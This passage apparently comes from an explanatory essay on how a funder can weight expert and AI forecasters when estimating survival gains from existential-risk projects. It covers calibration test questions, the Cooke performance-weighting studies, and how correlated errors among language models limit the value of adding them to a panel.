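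In one study, nine experts estimated what fishing and other benefits of the Great Lakes would be worth if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened and ships had not brought in invasive species. This resembles a funder's question, because a survival gain is also a difference between the real world and one that never existed. The experts were weighted by their answers to 13 test questions, and only two received any weight. Giving everyone equal weight produced similar medians, but ranges that were 34% wider on average. However, the test questions were about the real lakes in 2006, such as the weight of fish landed, so they could show who understood the existing lakes but not whose estimates were right for lakes without the invasive species.

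Performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions, has a good record on questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts gave ranges that a standard statistical test would reject. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored them on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. They also tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts by shuffling the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. In 20 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, while luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

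Much of the benefit came from asking for ranges. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method did, so performance weighting reduced the error by 39%, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report. Averaging whole distributions with equal weights reduced it by 32%, and a funder can get this part of the benefit without writing test questions. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

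The weights given to experts can depend heavily on which test questions are used. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* also notes that researchers can rarely check the answers to the real questions, so nearly all the evidence on weighting comes from the test questions.

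Relevant test questions are hard to find for experts estimating survival gains. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, won't do. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better on them than other people, and that their answers don't predict performance in their own field. Experts' ratings of one another don't work either. In a review of six panels, these ratings matched experience and publications but not actual performance. Colson and Cooke think expert judgment works best for quantities that somebody could measure in principle, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. Most existential risks depend on human behavior, and Colson and Cooke warn that there may be no predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on it.

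A funder could still ask raters how many governments adopted a campaign's proposal, or how much a new screening rule reduced the number of dangerous DNA orders suppliers filled. Like grantmakers' milestone records, these questions cover delivery and immediate effects, but not how much those effects raise the odds of survival. Hanea and colleagues note that raters' probabilities take far more test questions to score reliably than their estimates of quantities. A funder with ten imperfect questions would do better to show raters how often their ranges missed the correct answer, and then weight the raters equally, than to let one person decide the ranking.

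### AI systems on the panel

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In Metaculus's latest comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. That round ran from May to August 2026. The gap was similarly small in the spring round (January to May), but in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. Forecasters can also copy the current market price on half of that benchmark's questions, the weakness that Dominus examined.

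An AI system can rate hundreds of proposals in an afternoon and answer a thousand test questions, more than a busy virologist would have time for. But a panel of several AI systems is equivalent to far fewer independent forecasters, because the systems tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of different language models had a correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

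The test most similar to estimating survival gains, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), asked small models for rough orders of magnitude. Two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, so using models from several companies may not help much. Asking one model many times removes its random variation but leaves its bias. The strongest models may make fewer mistakes than these small ones, but they could still share the mistakes they make.

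Some people try to create variety by telling one model to play several experts, such as a virologist, an economist and a skeptic. Metaculus found little or no improvement in two small trials of this, as the formula predicts if every character tends to make the same errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found on 113 Metaculus questions that the most useful models to add were both accurate and different from the rest.

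How much an AI system improves a panel of human raters depends mostly on whether its errors resemble theirs. Suppose five human raters have errors that correlate at 0.5, and the funder adds an equally accurate AI system. If its errors also correlate with theirs at 0.5, the panel's worth rises from 1.67 independent raters to 1.71. If its errors are independent of theirs, the panel is worth 2.25. The smaller improvement seems more likely for estimates of survival gains, because language models learned from the same forum posts and published estimates that the human raters have read. Human raters who consult the same model before answering will also start to share its errors.

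A funder can limit this by having people write down their first estimates before they see any AI output, and by keeping those estimates separate from the AI's. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does something similar for political questions. It lists forecasts from three AI forecasting companies, with their reasoning, next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. If the AI system rates a fellowship far higher than the people do, its written reasons may be more useful to the panel than its number, because people can check them.
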